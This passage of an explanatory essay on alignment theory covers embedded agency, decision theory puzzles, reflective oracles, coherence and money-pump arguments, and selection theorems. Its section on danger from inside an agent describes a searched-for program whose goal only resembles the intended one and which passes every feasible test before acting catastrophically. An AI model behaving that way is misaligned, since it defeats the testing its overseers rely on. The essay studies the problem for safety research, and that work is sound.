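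A designer could instead make the agent occasionally try each action, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns from experience what a ten-dollar bill is worth. This often works, but a rare, unpredictable action may have different results from a habit. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have foreseen it. But if the agent learned from this that stealing pays and made it a policy, the interviewer would see that in the code and not hire it.

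People have no trouble taking the ten. Someone who imagines taking the five might think "I'd have to be blind", which is odd but harmless, because it still counts against the five. Demski and Garrabrant think the example exposes a gap in the theory, though they don't expect future AI systems to choose the smaller bill. People and other intelligent agents evidently have some way of weighing actions they won't take, but nobody has a satisfactory formal account of it.

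A further difficulty is that other agents, such as the interviewer, can predict an embedded agent's behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high, and his payoffs reward him for honesty. Alice loses p² dollars. Showing a low card brings p down to 0, so she loses nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he will conclude that any hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she has a high card. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, p stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every time.

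Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, Alice should do whatever her earlier self would have committed to before seeing the card, so she keeps even a low card hidden. However, her earlier self must foresee every situation she might face. That is easy with two cards, but an agent much smaller than its world will keep meeting possibilities it had never thought of.

### A model that leaves things out

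Most theorems about Bayesian learning assume that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, a condition called realizability. Emmy, who is part of the world she models, cannot store even one complete description of it, because that description would have to include a complete description of Emmy. Some guarantees hold without realizability. For example, if a reasoner gives a hypothesis a starting weight of 1/1,000, its total score under the standard logarithmic rule will never be more than about ten bits worse than that hypothesis's score, whatever the truth is. But this guarantee only compares the reasoner's predictions with those of its hypotheses, so it does not ensure that the reasoner's beliefs are true.

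Suppose a reasoner tosses a fair coin but allows only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 30 per cent of the time or 70 per cent. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 70 per cent by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. In a long enough run of tosses, heads will be far ahead at some point and far behind at another. The reasoner therefore becomes nearly certain of one false hypothesis, then of the other, and never settles. Without realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses considered, estimates of hidden quantities and of causes can also be badly wrong. AIXI's guarantees about its predictions partly hold without this assumption, but all the known guarantees about its actions require it.

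An embedded agent would still face some obstacles however much memory it had. Its beliefs are part of the world it models, and other agents may respond to them. A map of an unfinished road, for example, cannot be accurate if the builders will look at it and then build something different. An embedded agent also has to think at several levels of detail, because planning a journey atom by atom is impractical, and these levels may contradict each other. If the agent improves its model of physics and the objects its goal refers to do not appear in the new model, it has to work out what the goal now means.

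Infra-Bayesianism, which the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has led, relaxes realizability by allowing hypotheses to be incomplete. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns one probability to every possible course of events. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent makes no assumption about which of them is correct. It picks the policy whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. Suppose the hypothesis puts the chance of rain somewhere between 40 and 70 per cent. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 60 in any weather, while going without has a utility of 100 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. At a 70 per cent chance of rain, going without has an expected utility of only 30, so the agent takes the umbrella. Such a hypothesis can describe the traffic lights in a city and leave the pedestrians entirely open, so a small agent could have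 a true hypothesis about a world it can't fully describe. However, the agent can only count on the worst-case expected utility its hypothesis allows, which may be low if the hypothesis leaves a lot open. Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) applies the approach to agents that must find themselves in their own model of the world.

### Successors and parts

An agent that can improve itself has to decide whether to trust the result. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as the same problem as building a successor, because an embedded agent's future self is another part of its environment. The agent can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because if it could work them out itself, it wouldn't need a smarter successor. It has to trust that the successor will pursue the right goal by means the agent can't foresee.

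Löb's theorem also makes it hard for an agent to justify trusting its successor. An agent might trust a successor that uses the same proof system because it believes that whatever the system proves is true. But if the system could prove that about itself for every sentence, Löb's theorem would let it prove every sentence, including false ones. An agent that trusts its future self without any such justification can put off a task forever, confident each day that it will do the task later. Demski and Garrabrant report positive results only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best one.

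The agent must also tell its successor what to aim for, and a measure that usually tracks the goal may stop doing so when something optimises it hard. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a partial remedy. Its designer chooses a trusted range of actions across which the measure's average error is at most c. The quantilizer then picks at random from the best-scoring fraction f of those actions. Its expected overestimate is at most c/f, so picking from the top 1 per cent could multiply the average error by up to a hundred. Someone still has to supply the trusted range and estimate c. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build another quantilizer, so the safeguard may not last beyond the first round of self-improvement.

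Danger can also come from inside the agent. A common way to solve a hard problem is to search through many programs for one that performs well, and the program it finds may itself be an agent whose goal only resembles the intended one. Demski and Garrabrant give a simple example of why testing might not catch this. Suppose a search returns a program whose code nobody can understand. It should print only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs print 1s for a very long time before they print a 0. The longest possible delay grows faster than any computable function of program length, so in the worst case no feasible test lasts long enough. Their real example is evolution, which selects organisms for reproduction but produced people, who want other things and sometimes use contraception to avoid reproducing.

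### Putting AIXI inside its environment

Several researchers have tried to repair AIXI instead of replacing it. They began with the problem of an AIXI agent whose environment contains a second one. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and no program can compute what AIXI does, so none can reproduce this environment. The first agent therefore assigns zero probability to the true hypothesis, and the theorem that its forecasts converge on the truth no longer applies.

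Game theorists say that an agent's beliefs have a grain of truth if they give some weight to what the other players will actually do. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if Bayesian players in a repeated game have such beliefs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. The condition is hard to meet. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that if a designer adds the second player's strategy to the list of strategies the first player considers possible, the second player will respond to the first player's new beliefs with a new strategy, which may also be missing from the list. The designer needs a list that already contains the best strategies of players who use that same list.

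In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to model agents that are part of the world they reason about. They used a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult. It answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than one half?", even when the program itself consults the oracle. This could lead to a contradiction if a program uses the oracle to ask that question about itself, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the true probability exactly equals the figure in the question. In this case it answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 half the time and neither answer is wrong.

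When AIXI and its environments can both consult the oracle, AIXI's possible environments include some that contain other agents of its own kind. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein later showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, these agents still need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. The agents also treat themselves as separate from the environment, even though it now contains other agents.

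*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google published with Marcus Hutter in November 2025, removes the last remaining separation between agent and world from the agent's beliefs. Its agents have hypotheses about whole universes, each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions as well as its observations. The agent can therefore learn about the world by observing its own actions.

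The difference matters when an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. For simplicity, suppose it considers four universes, each of which fixes both players' moves.

| Agent's move | Copy's move | Weight | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0.45 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0.05 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0.05 | 5 |
| Defect | Defect | 0.45 | 1 |

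To evaluate cooperation, the agent considers only the universes in which it cooperates. The copy cooperates in those with 90 per cent probability, so the expected reward is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If the agent defects, the copy cooperates with only 10 per cent probability, and the expected reward is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. A dualistic agent would not treat its own move as evidence about the copy's move, and would give the copy a 50 per cent chance of cooperating either way. It would expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, and would therefore defect.

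This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists object that the agent should defect, because its move can't cause the copy to do anything. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential theory partly because it allows new ways to cooperate and partly because it fits how current AI models make predictions. A causal decision theorist need not see either reason as evidence that the theory is correct.

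Meulemans and colleagues' main theorems show that if an agent gives some weight to the true universe, which includes the agent itself, its forecasts of both its observations and its own actions converge on the truth. To show that agents can meet this condition, they define a reflective universal inductor and prove that it exists. This predictor averages over programs, giving simpler ones more weight, and the programs can query the predictor's own forecasts. They also prove that a preference for simple universes always leads the agent to expect some connection between its own policy and its environment. A universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so inferring others' behaviour from one's own follows from Ockham's razor.

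A reflective oracle has to assign answers arbitrarily to programs that never finish, which distorts the weights. The new predictor avoids this, but it limits how often programs can query it, so its agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. They make up for this by predicting their own later choices. Agents with reflective oracles can plan over an infinite future, and agents with different starting weights can share one oracle.

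The five-and-ten problem returns in a milder form. To avoid dividing by zero, Meulemans and colleagues require the agent to give every action some probability after every history, which it will do if one of its universes is completely random. The forecast for an unlikely action is then defined, but as the cosmic ray example showed, it might not be reasonable. The convergence theorem covers only the actual course of events. If the agent has stopped taking an action, its forecast for that action depends on universes it considers improbable and no longer tests. An agent that starts with bad enough weights could presumably keep avoiding the ten-dollar bill because it expects a bad result, just as AIXI can keep avoiding a lever.

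The results about games have the same limitation. Given the grain of truth, the agents approach a state in which each does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. They approach a state that reflects how similar they really are only under further conditions. This is much more than was possible with earlier theories for agents that model each other and themselves. But these universes have fixed channels for actions and observations, and the agents still need an impossible device, so two of Emmy's four difficulties remain largely unaddressed.

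Cole Wyeth, who also works on AIXI, reached similar ideas in 2025. Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions and observations together, without an oracle. As Meulemans and colleagues describe it, joint AIXI can't be one of its own hypotheses, and Wyeth and Hutter showed that it fails to learn from certain adversarial sequences of actions and observations that no program can compute. This suggests that an agent that predicts its own actions also needs something like an oracle.

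Self-AIXI, a 2023 design, predicts its own future choices instead of planning them all. Its designers had shown that it would come to act like AIXI if its own policy was among the policies it considered, but not that a suitable set of policies existed. Wyeth and other colleagues also used reflective oracles to fill this gap. Wyeth's post *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (July 2025) combines evidential decision theory with a reflective-oracle version of Solomonoff induction. The word "unbounded" fits this whole line of research, which makes progress on self-reference by leaving aside the agent's limited size.

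### The describer's version of the four problems

MacDermott calls this programme the hunt for an embedded AIXI. He describes its four problems as ones that an ambitious agent, or its creator, would face when trying to achieve goals in the real world. He suggests five problems for people who want to understand a physical system as an agent, four of which correspond roughly to Demski and Garrabrant's.

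| Ideal-agent problem | Descriptive problem | What the describer wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | I/O channels | Which events count as the system's actions and observations? |
| Embedded world-models | Internal components | What does an agent contain besides goals and a world model, and how do the parts work mathematically? |
| Robust delegation | Future agents | How far do goals pass from an agent to its later self or its successors? |
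| Subsystem alignment | Subagents and superagents | When does an agent contain other agents, when does a group form one, and how are their goals related? |
| None | Identifying agents | Which parts of the world contain agents, and what are their goals and world models? |

A designer asking whether Emmy should count her copy's move as her own and a biologist asking where an organism's actions begin face the same problem. Neither is given a boundary around the agent, so both have to decide what belongs to it. In *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, Wentworth considers this problem central both to designing ideal agents and to describing existing ones. He thinks two other topics matter much more for design than for description: reasoning with Löb's theorem, and logical counterfactuals, such as what would follow if a program output something it provably won't. This is plausible,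 since an animal such as a cat doesn't search for proofs about its own source code. MacDermott likewise regards the dispute between causal and evidential reasoning as mostly a concern for ideal-agent theory.

Wentworth also thinks most problems about embedded world-models are central to both aims. Cats, companies and neural networks are smaller than the worlds they deal with, so none can be a Bayesian whose hypotheses include the complete truth. But the two aims may need different solutions. Reflective oracles and logical induction suit a designer who can ignore how much computation a method needs, while someone describing real systems would want to know which shortcuts those systems take.

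Wentworth and MacDermott differ somewhat over delegation. Wentworth considers the whole class of problems mainly relevant to design and only tangential to description, while MacDermott gives it a descriptive counterpart. They seem to have different questions in mind. Designers need to know how an agent could justify its trust in a smarter successor. Whether a company keeps its founder's aims after the founder leaves is a factual question that someone could study without a theory of justified trust. Subsystem alignment also has a factual side, and Demski and Garrabrant's own example of it, evolution, comes from nature.

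MacDermott's fifth problem has no counterpart in ideal-agent theory because that theory starts with the agent already given. In the five-and-ten problem, for example, one program is labelled "agent" and another "universe". Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that anyone who can ask which agent would do well in a problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, "which is most of the work". Someone trying to describe agents might start with the weights of a neural network or a model of every cell in a squirrel, with nothing labelled. They have to find out whether it contains an agent, and whether a mathematical model of that agent will be as accurate as physics or only as rough as economics.

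Ideal and descriptive models of agency aren't completely separate, because an embedded agent may have to identify other agents. Emmy, the embedded agent in Demski and Garrabrant's example, needs to recognise her copies. An AI system that is supposed to learn what people want must first identify those people, which Demski and Garrabrant list among the unsolved parts of robust delegation. Designing such a system would therefore require at least some of a descriptive theory of agency.

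## Whether capable agents must become coherent

Kahneman and Tversky's subjects did not maximise expected utility, and no embedded agent could do so perfectly. Many alignment researchers still expect expected utility theory to describe advanced AI systems fairly well. They argue that an agent whose preferences fit no utility function will sometimes needlessly give up things it values, and that the process that makes an agent capable will tend to remove this behaviour. If they are right, researchers could learn a lot about future AI systems from ideal-agent theory before those systems exist.

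### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The usual starting point is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has four axioms:

- **Completeness.** For any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
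- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y when it would otherwise get Z in both cases. This holds for every Z and every p above 0 and below 1.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

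An agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them. Unlike Savage's theorem, this one takes the probabilities as given.

The proof constructs the utilities by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 100 to the best. The utility of any outcome in between is the percentage chance of getting the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, that the agent likes exactly as much. The agent with the coin gave £40 a utility of 60, so it would be indifferent between £40 and a 60 per cent chance of £100. Completeness means that the agent can always make the comparison, and continuity means that such a chance exists. Independence means that each outcome in a lottery can be replaced with its equivalent gamble, which reduces the whole lottery to a single chance of the best outcome. Transitivity means that these replacements don't change how the agent ranks lotteries.

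The theorem gives no reason to obey the axioms. An agent that breaks one of them has no utility function, but it takes a separate argument to show that this is bad for the agent.

### Paying to go in a circle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to show this in his essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No utilities fit these preferences, because the utility of onion would have to be higher than itself. If this person starts with a slice of mushroom pizza, they will pay a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swap the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom for free. They end up with the slice they started with and one penny less.

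Decision theorists call this a money pump because the other party can repeat it. In a version Yudkowsky adapted from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, someone prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. They pay $50 for each taxi ride to the next city, so each lap costs $150 and leaves them back in Berkeley. The person has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy, in this case staying in Berkeley, would have been better in some respect they care about and no worse in any other.

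Yudkowsky builds a similar money pump for the Allais gambles. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. Suppose someone with these preferences faces a coin toss and a switch that starts at A. On heads they get nothing. On tails they get $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, A gives them a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and B a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, so they pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, they now prefer the certain $1 million and pay another penny to move it back. Leaving the switch at A would have saved them a penny on heads and two pennies on tails.

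The dispute between Savage and Allais needed this kind of further argument. Allais could still have answered that someone who foresees the second offer can decide beforehand to refuse it, and so keep the gamble they preferred at the start. Whether an agent may hold itself to an earlier plan in this way matters a great deal.

An incoherent agent can do worse by its own goals even when nobody is exploiting it. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a hospital administrator cares only about saving as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, and a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. An administrator who pays for the transplant and turns down the machine could have saved two more lives and spent $900,000 less by doing the reverse. Ignoring complications with very large purchases, an administrator who saves as many lives as the budget allows will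 behave as if each life had a single price, even if they would be horrified to name one.

Yudkowsky admits in a footnote that his examples are only intuitive arguments that coherence theorems ought to exist, not real theorems of that kind. He claims that many separate results of this sort point to probabilities and utilities, and that no rival theory has comparable support.

### From wasted pennies to advanced AI

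To reach a conclusion about AI, one also has to assume that capable systems will stop wasting things. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page Yudkowsky wrote for a reference site, gives several reasons to expect this. Programmers who see their system spending money on circular taxi rides will fix it. Training that rewards good results will favour a system that stays put, and a system able to modify itself may notice the loss and do the same. None of them needs to care about rationality or to have heard of the axioms. (Selection theorems are attempts to prove results of this kind.)

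Yudkowsky predicts that humans will not be able to identify any large incoherence in an advanced agent in advance, because if they could spot it easily, so could the agent. He does not expect the agent to be perfectly coherent, which would take far too much computation. For example, it might give a difficult mathematical statement a low probability until someone mentions a useful lemma, and then give a higher probability to the statement and the lemma both being true. Two statements can't be more probable together than one of them is alone, so the two estimates are inconsistent, although the agent never held both at once. Yudkowsky allows for exceptions to his prediction, such as incoherences that do no damage, or a powerful system built by running fixed algorithms on enormous computers. He also warns developers not to rely on coherence alone to keep a design safe.

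### Every behaviour maximises something

In 2018 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches is a perfect expected utility maximiser if every history in which it makes exactly the twitches it does make has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, summarises his argument as follows. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The reply accepts the argument as technically sound but claims that Shah misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

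The same redescription works on a money pump. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. One can say that it prefers a banana to an apple at the first moment, a carrot to a banana at the second, and an apple to a carrot at the third. These preferences are not circular, because having a fruit at one moment is a different outcome from having it at another. Katja Grace makes the same point about air travel in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). A passenger who flies somewhere and comes home has paid to end up where they began, but the airline has not money-pumped them, because they wanted the trip.

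Whether an agent is incoherent therefore depends on which differences between outcomes it is supposed to care about. People who go on holiday and return home are incoherent if only their location at each moment counts, but no behaviour is incoherent if an agent's whole history counts. Even Kahneman and Tversky's subjects are coherent if winning nothing after turning down a certain prize counts as a worse outcome than simply winning nothing. Yudkowsky considers a similar defence and grants that people might value the feeling of certainty, but he doubts that one minute of it is worth giving up a good chance of $5 million.

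Shah's point shows that the theorem predicts almost nothing about an AI system without a separate assumption that the system cares about results. It doesn't refute the money pump, since Yudkowsky states what the agent wants in each of his examples. Grace accepts that any observed behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that agents still lose out by being incoherent, which pushes them towards having goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that this pressure may not affect a system with no preferences that its choices could frustrate.

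Training could supply the missing assumption. If a developer rewards a delivery robot for the number of parcels it delivers in an hour, circular journeys will lower its score, and training will tend to remove any preference for them. One can then predict with some confidence that the robot won't drive in circles, but that prediction depends mostly on knowing what the developer rewards.

### An agent with a gap in its preferences

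Arbital's *Coherence theorems* claims roughly that an agent must be using a dominated strategy if nobody can interpret its behaviour as following one consistent ordering of preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem establishes this. He points out that, among the results people usually cite, the von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems do not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they only restrict an agent's beliefs. Someone who thinks a coin has a 60 per cent chance of heads and a 70 per cent chance of tails will give up a whole apple for 0.8 of an apple on heads and 0.8 on tails, since they value that offer at 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. If their probabilities added up to only 0.9, they would refuse to give up one apple for 1.1 apples on either result, since they would value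 that offer at 0.99 apples. These arguments show that the probabilities of heads and tails should add up to exactly 1, but they do not restrict the person's preferences.

Yudkowsky thinks the real argument for coherence is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Under its conditions, a policy that no other policy dominates must maximise expected utility for some set of probabilities. But as Thornley notes, those conditions already include complete and transitive preferences.

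An agent can have incomplete preferences even if it always chooses one of two things when it has to. This is because an agent can lack a preference in two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once a dollar is added to it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might have no preference, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

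Gaps seem to make an agent easy to exploit. Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg with the loss of a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but it has a gap between B and each of the others. It can take A now or move on to a choice between B and A-minus. Its preferences allow it to move on and then take A-minus, which leaves it with the egg but a dollar poorer than if it had taken A at the start.

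Its preferences don't force it to do this either. Thornley's agent follows the rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having turned down A, it can't take A-minus, so it takes B. The rule never makes it act against its preferences, because it didn't prefer A-minus to B. An agent indifferent between A and B wouldn't need the rule, since it would already prefer B to A-minus.

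Thornley argues, roughly, that the agent completes its preferences only once it has turned down a wide enough range of options, which may take a very long time or never happen. Seeming to acquire a preference for B over A-minus is not enough. Until then, an observer could detect the gap in the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent chooses A over B, later swaps A for B, and then refuses to swap B for A plus a dollar. If its preferences have stayed the same, the first two choices show that it strictly prefers neither A nor B, and the refusal shows that it isn't indifferent between them, since an indifferent agent would have accepted the dollar.

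Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book defends money-pump arguments for the axioms, objected to Thornley's rule. A is no longer available by the second choice, and neither remaining option is better than A-minus, so he thinks the agent has no reason to reject A-minus. On his view, a rational agent considers only what it can still get. Thornley was willing to grant this because he was predicting what advanced AI systems might do, and they might follow the rule whether or not rationality permits it. Most people let past choices affect later ones, and an AI system could remember its own choices better than people do.

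Thornley's example refutes the claim that a capable agent must close the gaps in its preferences or lose money. The example also matters for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Thornley has shown that an agent with gaps and a rule for managing them could do well, but not that training would produce such an agent.

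### Whether immunity is worth its price

Bales suspects that the money pump argument for completeness works for modelling an AI system's behaviour. He finds a clearer failure in the argument for continuity. An agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent or any smaller figure. This agent violates continuity, and its payments may look foolish, but each one reduces its risk, so it never suffers a guaranteed loss. A system that assigned infinite disvalue to infinite suffering might behave this way.

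Bales also doubts that capable agents will avoid every real money pump. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. In principle, an outsider could exploit this cycle. Companies keep voting anyway, presumably because few outsiders can do so or because voting has other benefits. Bales admits that the example is only suggestive, as is the finding that many animals come closer to obeying the axioms than humans do.

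His main argument weighs the benefits of coherence against the effort of achieving it. To run a money pump, someone has to know the agent's incoherent preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to trade. Most real exploitation uses lies, threats or better information, and coherent preferences don't protect against those. The effort spent making a system coherent could instead have made it better at spotting fraud. An AI system with circular preferences might also have reason not to build a coherent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with a consistent ranking must lack one of those preferences, and might pay for a swap that the original system considers a change for the worse.

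Bales concludes that pressure to avoid exploitation will probably push AI systems closer to expected utility maximisation, especially in situations they meet often or where someone is likely to exploit them. This is fairly close to Yudkowsky's prediction, which concerns only incoherence that humans can foresee. Bales is less sure how far the pressure will push them, and he thinks any useful prediction needs independent evidence about what preferences the systems will have. Experimenters have begun to measure how coherent language models' preferences are.

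### A market that nobody can pump

Wentworth's puzzle about financial markets shows that a system can resist every money pump and still have no utility function. As he explained on AXRP, the rate at which a market will exchange Apple shares for Google shares depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which in turn depends on their earlier trades. The usual arguments for coherence assume that an agent's preferences do not depend on its history.

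He gave no figures for individual traders, but a market of two traders is enough for an example. Ann keeps three-quarters of her wealth in Apple, and Ben keeps three-quarters of his in Google. The table shows two ways they could divide 160 shares of each company.

| | Ann's Apple | Ann's Google | Ben's Apple | Ben's Google | Price of one Apple share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 120 | 40 | 40 | 120 | 1 Google share |
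| Ann five times richer | 150 | 100 | 10 | 60 | 2 Google shares |

Suppose an outsider offers 1.5 Google shares for one Apple share. The market with equal wealth will accept, while the one where Ann is richer will refuse and would make the opposite trade. Both markets hold the same total number of each share, so no utility function over those totals can fit both responses.

The outsider can't pump either market. Ann and Ben have already made every exchange between themselves that would benefit one without harming the other, so no smaller collection of shares could leave them both as well off. Any series of trades that shrank the collection would harm at least one of them, who would refuse.

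Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued about this with Wentworth and later wrote up the conversation as a stylised dialogue, which Wentworth did not think seriously misrepresented him. Soares replied that Wentworth was using the wrong outcomes, because a market could have preferences over who holds what even if it has none over the totals. As with Shah's twitching robot, whether a system counts as coherent depends largely on how one describes the outcomes.

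Wentworth answered that the market would still pass up free gains. Suppose one deal would take an Apple share from Ann and give Ben two Google shares, and another would give Ann three Apple shares and take two Google shares from Ben. Ann vetoes the first deal and Ben vetoes the second. They lose nothing to a money pump, but they miss a guaranteed gain, since accepting both deals would have given Ann two more Apple shares and left Ben with what he had.

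Soares conceded that a system must take guaranteed gains as well as resist money pumps to have a utility function, and that he had sometimes blurred the two conditions. But he thinks sufficiently clever traders would meet both. Ann and Ben would accept both deals, and Ann would give Ben one of her extra shares. Even if they could not pay each other, they could sometimes agree on a policy in advance. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether they are offered $1,000,000 for Ann at a cost of $1 to Ben, or the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects to gain $499,999.50. This resembles the updateless reasoning for why Alice should keep her low card hidden.

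The traders could not work out how to divide such gains from their utility functions alone, because units of utility have no fixed exchange rate between people. Soares would add facts about what each trader considers fair. Wentworth said the argument had changed his mind somewhat, but pointed out that the pancreas and the thalamus will not start making side deals over energy, and that traders in today's financial markets coordinate poorly.

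Soares agrees that many existing systems are worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding money pumps, but he doesn't think this matters much for alignment, because he expects AI systems powerful enough to be decisive not to leave free resources behind. Wentworth thinks it matters a lot, because he takes a mismatch between real agents and the mathematics of ideal ones as a strong hint that the mathematics is wrong. He also wants to learn what humans value, and he bets that most humans are more like a market that nobody can money-pump than like an agent with a single utility function.

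## Theorems about every agent that performs well

Coherence arguments start from a pressure, the loss of money or some other resource, and try to work out what sort of agent will remain under it. Wentworth wants many more results of this kind. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), he uses the term for any theorem about which agents are favoured by natural selection, AI training or competition for profit across a broad class of environments.

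The strongest results so far concern world models. Jonathan Richens, David Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent reveal how its environment works, whatever the agent's design. Such an agent must therefore know a lot about its environment, but the proof leaves open whether the agent contains anything an engineer would recognise as a model.

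### The type signature of an agent

In programming, a function's type signature gives the kinds of input it takes and the kind of output it returns, but not how it works. Wentworth uses the term for the answers to three questions about an agent. The last column of the table gives the answers that would follow if coherence arguments succeeded.

| | Question | Answer from coherence arguments |
|---|---|---|
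| Representation | What are the agent's main components, and which mathematical objects can represent them? | A utility function and a probability distribution |
| Interfaces | What passes between the components, and between the agent and the world? | Observations update the probabilities, and the agent picks the bet with the highest expected utility |
| Embedding | How do the components relate to the physical system? | Only through behaviour: the system bets as if it had them |

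Wentworth doesn't think these answers suit real agents well. People care about things such as whether a friend is happy, and nobody can settle a bet on that directly. The right answers also depend on the environment. *Understanding Selection Theorems* points out that an agent playing Pac-Man can represent the state of the world as the picture on the screen, because it contains everything the agent needs. In poker, a representation limited to what the player can see would leave out the opponents' hidden cards.

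Most selection theorems assume part of the signature and derive the rest. Wentworth's own result about markets changes only the representation. If a system has an internal state that it can't bet on, such as how wealth is divided between Ann and Ben, a strategy that no other strategy dominates can belong to a committee of utility maximisers instead of a single one. He has proved this for choices without uncertainty and conjectures that it holds more generally.

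A proof that some agents do worse than others predicts which agents will be selected only if the selection process can find the better ones, as Wentworth's follow-up post, *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021), acknowledges.

### Which gamblers survive

One of Wentworth's examples is the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing how much to stake on a bet. Suppose a gambler repeatedly faces a bet at even odds with a 60 per cent chance of winning, and stakes a fraction f of their wealth each time. A win multiplies their wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In the long run they win 60 per cent of the bets, so their wealth grows on average by a factor of

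(1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4 per bet.

This is highest when f is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, where it equals about 1.02.

| Fraction staked | Growth in expected wealth per bet | Long-run growth per bet | What £100 becomes after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | £450 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | £749 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | £78 |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin | £0 |

Staking everything gives the highest expected wealth. After ten bets, the expected value of £100 staked this way is £619, but this comes from a 0.6 per cent chance of £102,400 and a 99.4 per cent chance of nothing. Every further bet raises the expected value and lowers the chance of having any money. The gambler who stakes 20 per cent follows the Kelly rule, which is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth at each bet. With probability 1, this gives the highest long-run growth rate.

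The gambler who stakes everything can be rational. If their utility is the amount of money they have, they obey all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and each bet is correct by their own standard. This is why Wentworth finds the Kelly rule interesting. The gamblers who still have money after a thousand bets will be ones who act as though they value the logarithm of wealth, even though the rule gives nobody a philosophical reason to value it. They might have worked out the rule, copied it from someone else or simply been timid.

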